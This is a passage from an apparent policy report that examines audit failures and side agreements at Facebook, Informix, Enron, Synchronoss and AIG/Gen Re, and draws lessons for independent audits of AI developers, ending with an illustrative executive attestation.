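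MLex's *Facebook's comprehensive privacy improvements after US FTC order had gaps and weaknesses* quotes Protiviti's view that the program's structure was "logical and appropriately comprehensive". But Protiviti also concluded that "substantial additional work is required" and that Facebook needed to invest more. One weakness was Facebook's independent oversight of privacy, which it still had to develop. The FTC later wrote that the problems with third parties were particularly significant because they involved the same areas that had led to its earlier case.

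The public could learn little more than that. MLex, a news service that covers regulation, requested the report under the Freedom of Information Act, and the FTC released it in two heavily redacted parts. Swift found that the redactions covered the specific weaknesses, how Protiviti had tested outside apps, and the number of documents it had reviewed. Facebook, by then renamed Meta, said that the redactions protected confidential commercial information and were standard practice. Disclosing unfixed weaknesses could help someone misuse users' data, but disclosing the number of documents reviewed seems less likely to do so.

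### Whether the stronger terms made the assessor more critical

Protiviti's published conclusions were more critical than PwC's, and the terms of the 2020 order probably explain some of the difference. PwC gave an overall opinion on whether the controls worked. The 2020 order required the assessor to look for gaps and justify its evidence, and an assessor with those instructions tends to report more gaps even if it is no more independent.

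But too much changed at once to be confident about the cause. Facebook had largely rebuilt its privacy program, and the new version had been running for only six months when Protiviti assessed it, so any competent assessor would have found unfinished work. The program also had to meet far more detailed requirements than the one PwC had assessed, which gave it more ways to fall short. And the FTC had just dropped one assessor for lack of rigour, so Protiviti had good reason to be strict whatever the order required.

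The earlier assessments may also look more lenient than they were, because PwC found a serious weakness in 2013 but the public saw only its favourable opinion. If more of both reports were public, the gap between the two firms might narrow.

The regulator's approval probably explains little of the difference, since PwC had government approval too. The instructions to identify gaps and not rely primarily on managers seem more important. An AI developer could adopt both instructions without waiting for a law by writing them into its contract with an auditor. It would have more difficulty reproducing a regulator's power to reject the auditor.

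Meta's later assessments could in principle help settle the question. In its reply to the FTC, Meta (2024) argued that it had dealt with all of Protiviti's 2021 findings and that the 2023 assessment affirmed the program's design. If Meta is right, the critical report led to real improvements. But an assessor can also become more lenient as it gets to know a client, and a favourable report alone can't show which happened.

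### What the FTC did with the findings

Unlike PwC's 2013 finding, Protiviti's report led the FTC to act publicly. In May 2023, about 22 months after receiving the report, the FTC proposed tightening the order again. Its staff had concluded that the most serious deficiencies and the number of weaknesses posed substantial risks to the public. The FTC also accused Meta of misleading users in two ways that did not depend on Protiviti's findings. It alleged that some apps had kept receiving the data of people who had stopped using them, and that coding errors had let children on Messenger Kids talk to contacts their parents had not approved.

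The proposed order would ban Meta from making money from data about users under 18. It would also bar Meta from releasing any new or modified product until the assessor confirmed in writing that the privacy program fully complied and had no material gaps. This resembles the prior approval that prosecutors imposed on Practice Fusion, but it would cover every product instead of only sponsored alerts. It would give the assessor much more power, and so give Meta a stronger incentive to find an accommodating one. The privacy committee and the FTC would have to guard against this each time they approved an assessor.

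Meta called the allegations baseless and said it had spent vast resources on its privacy program. Critics also objected to how the FTC had used the report. American Action Forum's *Biden FTC's Regulation Through Consent Decree* points out that the report was only the first in a series, that Protiviti had found the program's foundations in place, and that Meta already had plans to fix the gaps. By this argument, the FTC should have waited for the next report, which was due within months.

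When an audit's findings go to a regulator, a related risk is that staff may say less to the auditor if the company expects each weakness it admits to become an accusation. The duty to disclose material facts limits this risk, but an employee can comply and still not be very helpful. But if the regulator never acts on critical findings, the company has less reason to fix anything. It would help if the regulator were more lenient about problems the company disclosed and fixed than about those it concealed.

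Meta asked a federal court to stop the FTC from changing the settlement through an internal proceeding. Judge Timothy Kelly refused in November 2023, ruling that his court lacked jurisdiction, according to Bloomberg's *Judge Denies Meta Bid to Force FTC Into Court Over Privacy Deal* (2023). Two days later, Meta (2023) filed a separate lawsuit arguing that the FTC's proceeding was unconstitutional because the agency acted as both prosecutor and judge.

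The dispute was still going on in November 2026. *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported that a lawyer for Meta told a federal judge in Washington that month that the court, not the FTC, had exclusive jurisdiction over the settlement. More than five years after Protiviti's first report, the parties had not settled who could change the order. In the meantime, the existing terms still required Meta to obtain an assessment every two years.

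Meta accepted somewhat different terms in August 2026, when it settled a case with 29 states over harms to children and teenagers. Meta and a committee of the states will choose the auditor together, and the auditor will publish executive summaries of its reports, according to Hunton's *Court Approves Meta Settlement With 29 States Over Alleged Harms to Children*. The auditor will also have broad access to company information and direct contact with the states' attorneys general, according to National Law Review's *Meta Settles Multistate Child Safety and Privacy Litigation*. A critical finding is therefore less likely to go unused than if a single agency received it, though the public may not learn of it if the auditor leaves it out of the summary.

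## Informix and Enron: side letters kept from financial auditors

Outsiders still don't know whether PwC read Facebook's data-sharing contracts. Financial audits tend to leave a better record, because when a company's published accounts are wrong, regulators and the company's board often investigate and describe what the auditor saw. Informix, a Californian database software company, and Enron, a Texan energy trader, both had to correct several years of accounts after their auditors learned of agreements that the auditors said they had not seen. Accountants call such an agreement a side letter if it is written.

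### How a side letter cancels a sale

Suppose a software company sells $900,000 of licences to ordinary customers in a year and spends $950,000. On December 28 it signs a contract with a reseller, a firm that buys licences to sell to its own customers. The reseller agrees to pay $100,000 within 90 days, and the company delivers the software. The company's bookkeepers record the sale twice, as they do every transaction, once as $100,000 of revenue and once as $100,000 that the reseller owes.

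On the same day, a salesman gives the reseller, which has no buyers yet, a letter promising that it can return any licences it doesn't resell and owe nothing for them.

Under the US accounting rules of the mid-1990s, a software company could record revenue only if it had delivered the software and had no further obligations, and if the fee was fixed, irrevocable and likely to be paid. The letter makes the fee revocable, so the company has to remove the $100,000 from its revenue.

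| | Contract alone | Contract and side letter |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from ordinary customers | $900,000 | $900,000 |
| Revenue from the reseller | $100,000 | $0 |
| Costs | $950,000 | $950,000 |
| Profit or loss | $50,000 profit | $50,000 loss |

The letter affects only a tenth of the company's revenue, but accounting for it turns a profit into a loss. An auditor who hadn't seen the letter would find a real contract, delivery and invoice.

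### Informix and its resellers

Informix regularly called itself the fastest-growing company in its industry. Much of its growth came from sales to resellers that had not found customers for the software. According to *In the Matter of Informix Corporation* (2000), an order from the US securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), Informix's salespeople and managers used written and oral side agreements to get resellers to sign. Some agreements promised refunds, and others promised that Informix's own sales force would find the customers. In others, Informix agreed to buy computers or services from the reseller, which effectively returned most or all of the licence fee. Informix settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

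Some Informix employees called one European reseller a revenue "bank". In 1995 the reseller committed to buy $9.5 million of licences but resold only $2.8 million of them. By the end of that year it was reluctant to take more, but it agreed to another $2.5 million after Informix's employees agreed to buy $2 million of computer hardware from it, some of it obsolete. That autumn, employees had also offered to pass the same pending sale to this reseller and two others, and Informix recorded revenue from all three.

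These deals left evidence, because the unsold licences piled up and Informix could usually see how many a reseller had left. By the autumn of 1996, some employees believed the auditors would object if the "bank" bought any more for resale, so they asked it to buy $3.9 million of licences for its own use. In return, a side agreement promised the reseller $3.9 million of profit from maintenance work.

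### Four tips to the auditors

In April 1997, a former Informix employee showed the auditors letters from customers that cast doubt on some European sales. The auditors recommended investigating about 20 customers. Informix's managers knew that the results might force them to correct the accounts, so they cut the number to five and had the law firm they had hired concentrate on whether the formal contracts were legally binding. The firm found that they were, but this finding did not address whether the side agreements should have stopped Informix from recording the revenue. The auditors concluded that Informix had wrongly recorded revenue on two of the five deals, but they proposed no change to the accounts for the $3.9 million one.

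In late June, a member of the corporate finance staff told the auditors about a side agreement with an Asian reseller. (The SEC calls this person a former employee, which may only mean that he or she had left by 2000.) Informix had recorded $4.7 million of revenue from the reseller in 1996 under a contract that required full payment by November 1997. The side agreement gave the reseller another year to pay. Under the accounting rules, a fee was presumed not to be fixed if any of it was due more than 12 months after delivery.

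The auditors said Informix would have to correct its 1996 accounts unless the reseller gave up the side agreement and got nothing in return. A senior manager persuaded the reseller to give it up by making another side agreement, a promise that Informix would buy about $3 million of unspecified goods and services, the same amount the reseller still owed. Informix told the auditors about the cancellation but not about the promise, and the auditors dropped their demand. The SEC later pointed out that cancelling the agreement in 1997 could not have made the 1996 revenue proper, so the auditors had also set the wrong test.

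Soon afterwards, an employee in Asia told the auditors about side agreements with other resellers, and the auditors began a wider check. During that check, a member of the corporate finance staff told them about side agreements with a European reseller, which a senior manager already knew about and had not immediately disclosed. The same staff member also told them about the $3 million promise. On August 7, 1997, Informix, by then under new management, announced that it would correct its accounts.

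Informix and its auditors later identified $114 million of irregularities in 1995 and 1996, in more than a hundred transactions. The total includes side agreements and other practices, such as backdated contracts. They had difficulty working out the full extent of the irregularities because backdating had made the documents unreliable and many of the salespeople had left. The company and its auditors decided to count sales to resellers only once the resellers had sold the licences on. That reduced reported revenue for 1994 to 1996 by a total of $311 million and turned a 1996 profit of $97.8 million into a loss of $73.6 million.

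All four discoveries began with someone who worked or had worked at Informix. The SEC's order does not say why these people spoke up, but they had advantages over an outsider. They could see documents the auditors had not asked for, and they knew whom to tell. At least some of them worked in finance, where people would know why a later payment date mattered. According to the SEC, Informix's controls were weak mainly because many of the finance staff who decided when to record revenue reported to sales managers, who pressured them.

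### Chewco and the 3% rule

Enron's most damaging side agreement concerned a debt. In 1993 Enron and CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, formed an investment partnership called JEDI. Because they controlled it jointly, Enron could leave JEDI's debts off its balance sheet. In 1997 Enron wanted to buy out CalPERS for $383 million and needed a new partner to keep those debts off.

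Enron's staff created the partner themselves and named it Chewco. Michael Kopper, who worked for Enron's chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, ran it. A special committee of Enron's board described what happened next in *Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002), known as the Powers Report.

Accountants call a company like Chewco a special purpose entity. Under the rules of the time, Enron could treat Chewco as independent only if an outside owner controlled it and had put in at least 3% of its capital. That 3% had to remain at risk, which meant nobody could guarantee it or return it to the owner.

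Chewco needed about $11.5 million to meet the 3% test because the rest of its money came from a $240 million bank loan guaranteed by Enron and a $132 million advance from JEDI. Nobody outside Enron wanted to invest. Kopper put in $125,000, and Barclays Bank supplied the other $11.4 million through two companies above Chewco. The paperwork let Barclays treat this money as a loan and Enron treat it as an investment. This dual treatment was not unusual then.

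As security, Barclays required the two companies to put $6.6 million in cash into reserve accounts pledged to repay it. On December 30, 1997, an Enron officer and Kopper signed a letter agreement allowing Chewco to fund the reserves with money from JEDI, and JEDI wired the cash to Barclays that day. Because the reserves protected that part of Barclays' money, at most $4.9 million was still at risk. This was about 1.3% of Chewco's capital, so Chewco failed the test from the start. JEDI's accounting treatment depended on Chewco's, so Enron should have included both in its accounts.

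Enron did so almost four years later. Its board asked for a briefing on Chewco in late October 2001, after press reports. Staff who went through the documents found the papers on the reserve accounts and took them to Enron's auditor, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen. On November 8, Enron announced that it would correct its accounts back to 1997. Including Chewco and JEDI had these effects, in millions of dollars:

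| Year | Net income first reported | Reduction | Debt added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 105 | 28 | 711 |
| 1998 | 703 | 133 | 561 |
| 1999 | 893 | 153 | 685 |
| 2000 | 979 | 91 | 628 |

The reductions totaled $405 million, about 15% of the profit Enron had reported for those years. Enron filed for bankruptcy on December 2. Chewco was only part of the reason. Enron had also announced large losses from other partnerships in October, and Powers and colleagues wrote that the announcements together had destroyed the market's confidence in the company.

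### What Andersen had seen

Ten days after Enron's bankruptcy, Andersen's chief executive, Joseph Berardino, testified that it appeared "important information was not revealed to our team" (U.S. House of Representatives, *The Enron Collapse*, 2001). According to his account in the Los Angeles Times' *Enron Was Warned of Violations, Auditor Says*, Enron told Andersen in 1997 that a large international bank held an $11.4 million stake in Chewco, but Andersen had only recently learned of a separate agreement with the bank. In written testimony reported in Fox News' *Auditor Says Enron Hid Critical Info*, he said Andersen would have required Enron to put Chewco on its balance sheet if it had known about the agreement.

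Berardino told the U.S. House of Representatives that one part of Enron had arranged the bank's stake and a completely separate part had arranged the cash, and that he didn't know whether the failure to tell Andersen was wilful. The Powers Report makes an accidental omission somewhat harder to believe. Many of the Enron employees involved, including the officer who had signed the letter agreement, said they did not remember the reserve accounts. But others said that people at Enron had discussed the accounts openly, and many documents from the time supported them, though this does not prove that anyone told Andersen.

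Andersen could have found the money without the letter. Its working papers show that it knew JEDI had paid $16.6 million to Chewco, and that it had traced cash payments to JEDI's records. The $6.6 million came out of that sum and went to the bank that was supposed to be Chewco's outside investor. Powers and colleagues did not know how far Andersen had followed the cash, or whether it should have found the reserve accounts. They had seen only some of its working papers, and Andersen would not discuss Chewco with them. Berardino disputed the broader charge that Andersen had refused to cooperate, claiming that Enron had stopped trying to include it in the investigation (CNN/Money, 2002).

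Andersen also made a serious mistake when, by its own account, nobody had hidden anything from it. It approved a smaller partnership, LJM1, which failed the same 3% test and accounted for about a fifth of the correction. Berardino called the approval an honest error of judgement. Full disclosure of the Chewco agreement would probably have helped, but Andersen might still have misapplied the rule, as it did with LJM1.

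Powers and colleagues went further in a passage quoted in CNN/Money's *Enron scathed in report* (2002), writing that the evidence suggested Andersen had not fulfilled its professional responsibilities in its audits or its duty to tell the board about weak controls over deals with insiders. C.E. Andrews, a senior Andersen partner, replied that the report was a "self-review" meant to shift blame away from Enron's leaders. He had a point about the report's origins, since Enron's board commissioned it and one of the three people who wrote it had been a director throughout. Even so, the strongest evidence against Andersen on Chewco comes from the firm's own working papers rather than from the board.

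Berardino said Andersen earned $25 million from Enron for the audit and $27 million for other work, including $13 million of consulting. (The transcript gives a total of $59 million, but these figures add up to $52 million.) Enron's records also show that Andersen billed it $5.7 million for advice on the Chewco and LJM partnerships, on top of its regular audit fees. An auditor that has helped to design a deal has less reason to look for faults in it later. Berardino did not believe the fees had compromised Andersen's independence. The Enron case alone can't show whether he was right, but an experiment with pollution audits in Gujarat has tested the effect of changing who pays the auditor.

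The 3% rule was itself weak. Under it, a genuine outside investment of about $11.5 million could have kept roughly $700 million of debt off Enron's 1997 balance sheet. Berardino said Andersen had long argued for a stricter test based on who bore the risks but had failed to persuade the rest of the profession.

### Duties that now apply to company accounts

Berardino told Congress that withholding information from an auditor was illegal, but when a congressman asked whether it was a crime or a civil offence, he was not sure. The SEC's Rule 13b2-2 was narrower than his answer implied. It barred directors and officers from making materially false statements to an auditor, and from leaving out facts if the omission made their other statements misleading. An officer who was never asked about side agreements could argue that he had said nothing misleading.

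Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after Enron's collapse. Section 303 bans directors, officers and anyone acting under their direction from fraudulently influencing, coercing, manipulating or misleading an auditor in order to make the accounts misleading. The SEC extended Rule 13b2-2 accordingly in 2003, and can now act against people who should have known that their conduct could make the accounts misleading, even without proof that they knew. The SEC also said that the rule might cover a customer who gave an auditor a false confirmation at an executive's direction. This matters for side letters because the customer is often the only other party with a copy.

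Written representations from management largely prevent managers from hiding side agreements by simply staying silent. The PCAOB, the US audit overseer, requires auditors to get a written statement from managers that there are no side agreements, written or oral, that the auditor has not been told about. If managers refuse to give the required representations, the auditor cannot issue a clean opinion. A manager who signs while hiding a side letter has made a false statement of the kind Rule 13b2-2 forbids.

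British law is in some ways stronger. The Companies Act 2006 uses three provisions together:

- Section 499 lets an auditor see a company's books at any time and demand information from its officers, employees and UK subsidiaries, though not legally privileged material.
- Under section 501, anyone who knowingly or recklessly gives the auditor a materially false or misleading answer to such a demand commits a crime, with a maximum sentence of two years in prison.
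- Section 418 makes the directors' report state that, as far as each director is aware, the auditor knows all the information it needs. Each director must also have taken the steps he or she ought to have taken to find that information and make sure the auditor has it.

Section 418 comes closest to a duty to volunteer information, because a director has to think about what the auditor hasn't seen. It would work less well where a few employees keep information from the board. A director who had never heard of Chewco's reserve accounts could have signed honestly if he had made a reasonable effort to find out. None of the three sections requires a customer or a bank to talk to the auditor.

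Auditors therefore rely on confirmation, which usually works because most counterparties have no reason to lie. The auditor chooses whom to ask, sends the request and receives the reply directly, so managers cannot alter it. Andersen could have asked Barclays whether it held any cash as security for its $11.4 million, but it is not known whether Andersen did. Barclays had insisted on the cash and, for its own purposes, described its money as a loan, so it had no obvious reason to deny holding security. But Andersen would have had to ask about security, because Barclays might have truthfully confirmed the $11.4 million without mentioning the cash.

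Informix's resellers are a harder case because many of them benefited from the side agreements and might have kept quiet. Confirmation requests can still catch a widespread practice. Suppose a fifth of a company's sales have side letters, and four in five of the customers involved would hide theirs. Each request has a 4% chance of exposing a side letter, so an auditor who sends 20 has about a 56% chance of learning of at least one (1 − 0.96²⁰). The auditor is much more likely to miss a single concealed deal like Chewco.

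### Synchronoss under the newer rules

All the American duties above were in force by the later part of the Synchronoss case. Synchronoss Technologies, a New Jersey company, sells software to telecommunications firms. In June 2022 the SEC charged it over conduct from 2013 into 2017, according to Radical Compliance's *SEC Hits Software Firm on Accounting Fraud*. Synchronoss had already corrected its accounts, removing about $190 million of revenue. It agreed to pay $12.5 million without admitting or denying the charges.

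Synchronoss used methods similar to Informix's. Norris McLaughlin's *Book Cooking Consequences*, a law firm's article that describes the Synchronoss case without naming it, says that the company pressed customers to buy before the end of a reporting period and gave some of them side letters protecting them from any loss. In at least one case it advanced the customer the purchase price. The company's general counsel drafted some of the supposed supporting documents and made misleading statements to the auditors.

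In another deal, Synchronoss recorded $4.35 million in 2015 from a large customer that had not agreed to buy anything. The customer warned executives more than once and confirmed in writing in June 2016 that it would not go ahead. Synchronoss still listed the amount as owed until the end of that year. Radical Compliance reports that nobody told the auditor, Ernst & Young, about the customer's refusals. Asking the customer directly would very likely have exposed the problem, because the customer had no side letter to protect and had already put its refusal in writing. It is unclear from the published accounts whether Ernst & Young asked.

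The newer duties did not prevent the fraud, but they gave the SEC more grounds for charges afterwards. It sued the former chief financial officer and the former controller, accusing them of intentionally misleading the auditor. Norris McLaughlin reports that the general counsel paid $25,000 and could not practise before the SEC for 18 months, while five other executives paid between $15,000 and $90,000 each. The founder and chief executive, whom the SEC did not accuse of misconduct, had to return more than $1.3 million in bonuses and profits from selling shares. The risk of losing a bonus might deter executives from hiding a side letter more than a $25,000 fine would, but only if they thought someone might find the letter.

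### What carries over to AI audits

These laws protect people who audit company accounts. An executive who lied to METR about a customer's version of a chatbot would not break Rule 13b2-2, because METR is not auditing the developer's accounts. A developer could promise similar disclosure in its contract with an AI auditor, but the auditor would have to enforce the promise against its own client, or publicise the breach if the contract allowed it.

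AI auditors would also lack much of the evidence that makes financial side letters risky to hide. A false sale has to appear in the accounts as money owed, and eventually the auditor can ask why nobody has paid. At Informix the unsold licences kept growing, and at Enron the cash went through a bank. If a developer adds a sentence about hotels to a system prompt, its accounts remain accurate. Instead of paying separately for the change, the hotel chain might renew a large contract that already covered customer support. Or a government might approve a data centre in exchange for a change it wanted. An auditor could trace every dollar in such cases and find only ordinary business.

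A developer could build a rough substitute for double-entry bookkeeping. It would log every change to a model's weights, prompts, filters and routing, and who requested it, and keep a separate list of every promise to an outside party about how a model behaves. The auditor would match the two, and the developer would have to explain any change without a request and any promise that had led to no change. This would catch careless omissions and make lying harder, since someone would have to falsify both lists. But the developer would keep both lists, so the auditor would lack an independent record like the one a bank keeps of a company's cash.

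Confirmation carries over better to AI audits. An AI auditor could write to a developer's largest customers and ask whether the developer had agreed to change a model's behaviour for them. A software company that had asked for shorter answers would probably say so. The hotel chain would have more reason to keep quiet, as Informix's resellers did, and a government might refuse to answer. The auditor would also need to know whom to ask. Financial auditors can take names from the list of customers who owe money, but a government that gave the developer a permit would not be on that list.

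The developer's financial auditor may already have read the hotel contract. It examines contracts to check when the developer should record revenue, and if the developer is a US public company, it also gets a signed statement about side agreements every year. But it would have little reason to care whether the chain's name came first in Germany. An AI auditor could ask for the contracts and side letters that the developer had already given its financial auditor, and the developer would have trouble arguing that collecting them was too much work.

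The Informix tips suggest that insiders could help AI auditors too. Some engineers and salespeople would know about a negotiated change, and Anthropic already encourages its staff to share information with METR's team. But Informix's finance staff had a clear rule that made a payment date in late 1998 obviously wrong, while an engineer asked to add one line about hotels might think it was ordinary work for a customer. Developers could give their staff an equally clear rule, such as reporting to the auditor any change to recommendations that an outside party has requested, whether or not that party paid.

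## AIG and Gen Re: requiring executives to swear that no side agreement exists

In 2005, US insurance regulators began requiring each insurance company's chief executive and chief financial officer to swear every year that they know of no undisclosed side agreement with a reinsurer, a company that insures other insurers. The rule followed a scandal over a deal between the insurer American International Group (AIG) and General Re (Gen Re), a reinsurer owned by Berkshire Hathaway.

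### When a contract counts as reinsurance

Suppose an insurer expects $50 million of hurricane claims but fears $200 million. It pays a reinsurer $10 million, and the reinsurer promises to pay any claims above $50 million. The insurer can then leave those claims out of its own liabilities. But if the insurer has also promised, in a side letter, to repay the reinsurer for those claims, it has only arranged a loan. Its accounts would still look as strong as if it had bought protection.

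US accounting rules therefore treat a contract as reinsurance only if risk passes to the reinsurer. According to the American Academy of Actuaries' *Reinsurance Attestation Supplement 20-1* (2007), the reinsurer must take on significant insurance risk, and a significant loss to the reinsurer must be reasonably possible. If a contract fails this test, the insurer has to record it as a deposit.

Actuaries can check whether a reinsurance contract transfers risk by simulating outcomes. In one sample calculation in the Academy's guidance, the reinsurer loses money in 5 of 20 simulated outcomes, with an average loss in those five of about 16% of the premium. Multiplying 25% by 16% gives an expected deficit of about 4% of the premium, which the insurer compares with a threshold it has chosen. But actuaries can only use the terms they have seen. If a side letter refunds the reinsurer's losses, the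 calculation still gives 4% even though the true figure is zero.

Finite reinsurance contracts deliberately transfer only a little risk. In his opinion on the AIG case, Chief Judge Dennis Jacobs described finite reinsurance as an acceptable accounting measure that has its uses. The charge in that case was that no risk had been transferred at all.

### AIG's $500 million of reserves

An insurer's loss reserves are the amount it records for claims it expects to pay. In the third quarter of 2000, AIG's loss reserves fell by $59 million, according to *Insurance [Snow] Job* (2011), a legal blog's summary of the case. AIG's share price dropped, and some investors feared the company was running down its reserves to meet its profit forecasts.

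At the end of October, AIG's chief executive, Maurice Greenberg, called Ronald Ferguson, his counterpart at Gen Re. In a later complaint against Gen Re, the SEC (2010) alleged that Greenberg wanted $200 million to $500 million of reserves without any actual risk. AIG would act as the reinsurer this time, with its subsidiary National Union taking over claims from a Gen Re subsidiary in Dublin under two contracts.

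| | In the written contracts | What the SEC alleged |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | National Union covers up to $600 million of claims for a $500 million premium, so it could lose $100 million | National Union took on no risk |
| First $490 million of premium | Gen Re's subsidiary owes it but keeps hold of the money | Gen Re's subsidiary never really owed it |
| Last $10 million of premium | Gen Re's subsidiary pays it to National Union | AIG supplied the $10 million beforehand in a side deal |

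The two companies also created documents to make it look as if Gen Re had proposed the deal. Gen Re received a $5 million fee, according to Insurance Journal's *Second General Re Executive Pleads Guilty in AIG Fraud Case* (2005). A company that takes on risk normally gets paid for it, but here AIG paid Gen Re. An auditor who traced the cash might have noticed this, though the $10 million AIG supplied did not appear in the contracts.

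AIG added $250 million to its reserves in the last quarter of 2000 and another $250 million in the first quarter of 2001. It recorded the same amounts as premiums, so the deal probably had little effect on its profit. Its purpose was to change the trend in reported reserves, which would otherwise have fallen for three quarters in a row. Analysts reacted favourably to the increase.

The deal came to light in early 2005, when New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, and other officials were investigating finite reinsurance. On March 30, AIG said publicly that the documents were improper and that it lacked evidence that risk had passed. It corrected its accounts on May 31, more than four years after it had first reported the false reserves.

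### Convictions, reversals and settlements

Two Gen Re executives, John Houldsworth and Richard Napier, pleaded guilty in 2005 and later received two years of supervised release. In February 2008, a jury convicted Ferguson, three other former Gen Re executives and one from AIG, and the court sentenced them to one to four years in prison.

On August 1, 2011, an appeals court vacated all five convictions and ordered a new trial because the trial judge had wrongly admitted data about AIG's share price and given the jury a faulty instruction, according to Rusch's *Second Circuit Vacates GenRe Convictions, Remands for New Trial*. The court rejected most of the defendants' other arguments. Insurance Journal's *Greenberg, New York AG Settle Long-Running Reinsurance Dispute* (2017) reports that prosecutors agreed to drop the charges in 2012 after the former executives admitted that "aspects" of the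 deal were fraudulent.

AIG paid $1.6 billion to settle with federal and state regulators over the Gen Re deal and other transactions, according to Insurance Observer. Greenberg paid $15 million in 2009 to settle the SEC's civil charges, without admitting or denying them. New York's lawsuit against him lasted until February 2017, when he agreed to give up $9 million in bonuses and Howard Smith, AIG's former chief financial officer, agreed to give up $900,000, according to the Associated Press' *NY state settles fraud lawsuit vs. former AIG CEO Greenberg* (2017).

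Greenberg acknowledged that the Gen Re deal was meant to increase AIG's reserves. He also said he had "initiated, participated in and approved" it and a second transaction (Carrier Management, 2017). Eric Schneiderman, then attorney general, presented this as an admission that Greenberg had approved two frauds. Greenberg and Smith disputed Schneiderman's account at a news conference (Insurance Journal, 2017).

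### What executives now swear

New York's insurance department acted first, announcing in March 2005 that chief executives would have to deny side agreements "under penalty of perjury", according to Insurance Journal (2005). PropertyCasualty360's *CEOs Must Take Oath On Reinsurance* (2005) reported that an industry group questioned whether the order was practical. The objection was reasonable, because a large insurer may have hundreds of reinsurance contracts, and its chief executive will not have negotiated most of them.

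Later that year, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state regulators agree on common reporting forms, adopted a national version. Foley & Lardner's *NAIC Adopts Enhanced Disclosure and Attestation Requirements for Finite Reinsurance Contracts* (2005) describes its terms. Both executives sign under penalty of perjury, but only "to the best of their knowledge and belief after diligent inquiry". They attest that:

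- "there are no separate written or oral agreements" with the reinsurer that would affect either side's losses under the contract;
- the company has documents showing the purpose of each contract and how much risk it transfers, unless the transfer of risk is reasonably self-evident;
- the company follows the accounting rules for reinsurance;
- it has controls to make sure that it does.

Insurers file the attestation by March 1 each year, and anyone can read it. State regulators and auditors can inspect the supporting documents. An insurer that has a side agreement must disclose it as an exception and attach an explanation. Executives who knowingly sign a false attestation risk prosecution for perjury, but those who searched properly and missed something do not.

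The attestation covers only contracts that still affect the insurer's accounts, and only reinsurance that the insurer has bought. AIG would not have had to attest to the deal that prompted the rule, because it was selling reinsurance. The buyer was a Dublin company that probably did not file annual statements with American regulators and so would not have had to attest either. Napier said he had been told it would be best to complete Gen Re's side of the deal outside the United States.

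It is unclear whether the attestation has changed what insurers do. The guidance from Foley & Lardner and the Academy dates from its first two years and contains no evidence either way. A checklist that the Wisconsin Office of the Commissioner of Insurance (2025) revised last December still lists the attestation as a required filing, but regulators can keep a form for decades without knowing whether it works. A researcher could count the exceptions insurers have disclosed and the contracts they reclassified in early 2006, but it would be hard to separate the attestation's effect from that of the prosecutions under way at the same time.

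### Why a signature can help an auditor who doesn't know what to look for

Like the written representations in a financial audit, an attestation would make executives either disclose the hotel deal or lie about it, even if the auditor had never heard of it. If they lie, a named person can be held responsible, which may not be possible if the company simply doesn't mention the deal.

Having to sign also gives honest executives a reason to investigate. In *Risk Transfer and Attestation*, a 2006 presentation to actuaries, Nelson advised insurers to read their complete contract files, check the accounts for unusual results, look for contracts that might be linked, and survey their underwriters, the staff who agree the terms. Foley & Lardner recommended that relevant employees sign supporting statements too, and expected that many insurers would be reviewing, for the first time, all the reinsurance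 they had bought. An outside auditor would struggle to do this work as well as the company's own staff, who know which deals were strange.

Regulators can also choose how specific the statement is. In some countries auditors have a general right to information, which leaves managers to decide what is relevant. An executive asked to deny any written or oral agreement affecting a loss has less room to argue that a side letter didn't seem important.

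### Oral deals, ignorant executives and liars

People who make oral side agreements often still need to write something down. The SEC alleged that from 1997 to 2002, Gen Re also sold sham reinsurance to a division of the insurer Prudential. Under about 22 contracts, the division paid in $197 million and got back $218 million, which was its own money plus interest, less Gen Re's fees. The agreement to return the money was oral, but Gen Re had described it on a presentation slide titled "Understandings" and listed "[h]andshake issues" as a disadvantage elsewhere in the presentation. Gen Re also kept a running account of the balance and shared it with some of the division's executives. Prudential settled related charges without admitting or denying them.

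Prudential was buying the reinsurance, so the later attestation would have covered these contracts. A diligent inquiry could have found the slides or the running account. An oral promise to change one sentence in a chatbot's system prompt would involve no balance to track and might leave no record except the change itself.

Executives may also sign honestly because their staff have hidden a side agreement from them. Requiring supporting statements from employees makes it harder to hide. Suppose four employees know about a deal, and each has a 30% chance of reporting it when required to sign. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%. But colleagues who arranged a deal together might also agree to keep quiet, which would bring the chance much closer to 30%. The duty of diligent inquiry at least prevents executives from arranging to be kept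 uninformed.

A good definition is harder to write. The insurance attestation covered only buyers, so it missed the other half of the market, which included the AIG deal. But under a broad definition, executives who have to list thousands of harmless arrangements may hand the job to a junior employee and sign without reading the result.

An executive who has arranged a sham deal may also sign a false denial, however it is worded. In the Prudential case, the SEC alleged that Gen Re wrote a letter dating the parties' deal to September 1997, when they had actually reached it in late December. Prudential's auditors accepted the letter as evidence. But if two people must sign, a false attestation requires both to be dishonest or badly informed, and it may be easier to prosecute than the underlying fraud. Prosecutors in the AIG trial lost the convictions partly because they had used share prices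 to show that the deal mattered to investors. A perjury case would depend more on what the signer knew.

### An illustrative attestation for an AI developer

The draft below is only an illustration. No regulator or developer has adopted it.

> After diligent inquiry, including written statements from the staff who negotiate with outside parties and the staff who can change our models, we attest to the best of our knowledge and belief that:
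>
> 1. The attached list names every agreement or request, written or oral, from an outside party that led us to change, or promise to change, how a model treats any person, organisation, product, government or public issue, or to relax a safety restriction. It includes changes that nobody paid for.
> 2. The list covers every model version that we or our affiliates served to anyone outside the company between January 1 and December 31, 2026, including versions for one customer, one country or a classified network. A version includes its weights, instructions, filters, settings and routing.
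> 3. For each change, the list gives the outside party, anything it gave or promised us, the purpose, and the versions and dates affected. The auditor may inspect the supporting files.
> 4. The list leaves out a change only if a customer made it with settings we offer to customers generally, and it affects only a service the customer runs under its own name.
> 5. We know of no other such agreement or request. We have attached and explained any exceptions.
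>
> Signed by the chief executive, the head of sales and the executive responsible for releasing models.

The head of sales signs because a chief financial officer might see only an ordinary contract. The third signer should know which versions exist. Clause 3 requires a stated purpose, but Practice Fusion's contract shows that a company can state a respectable purpose while having a different one.

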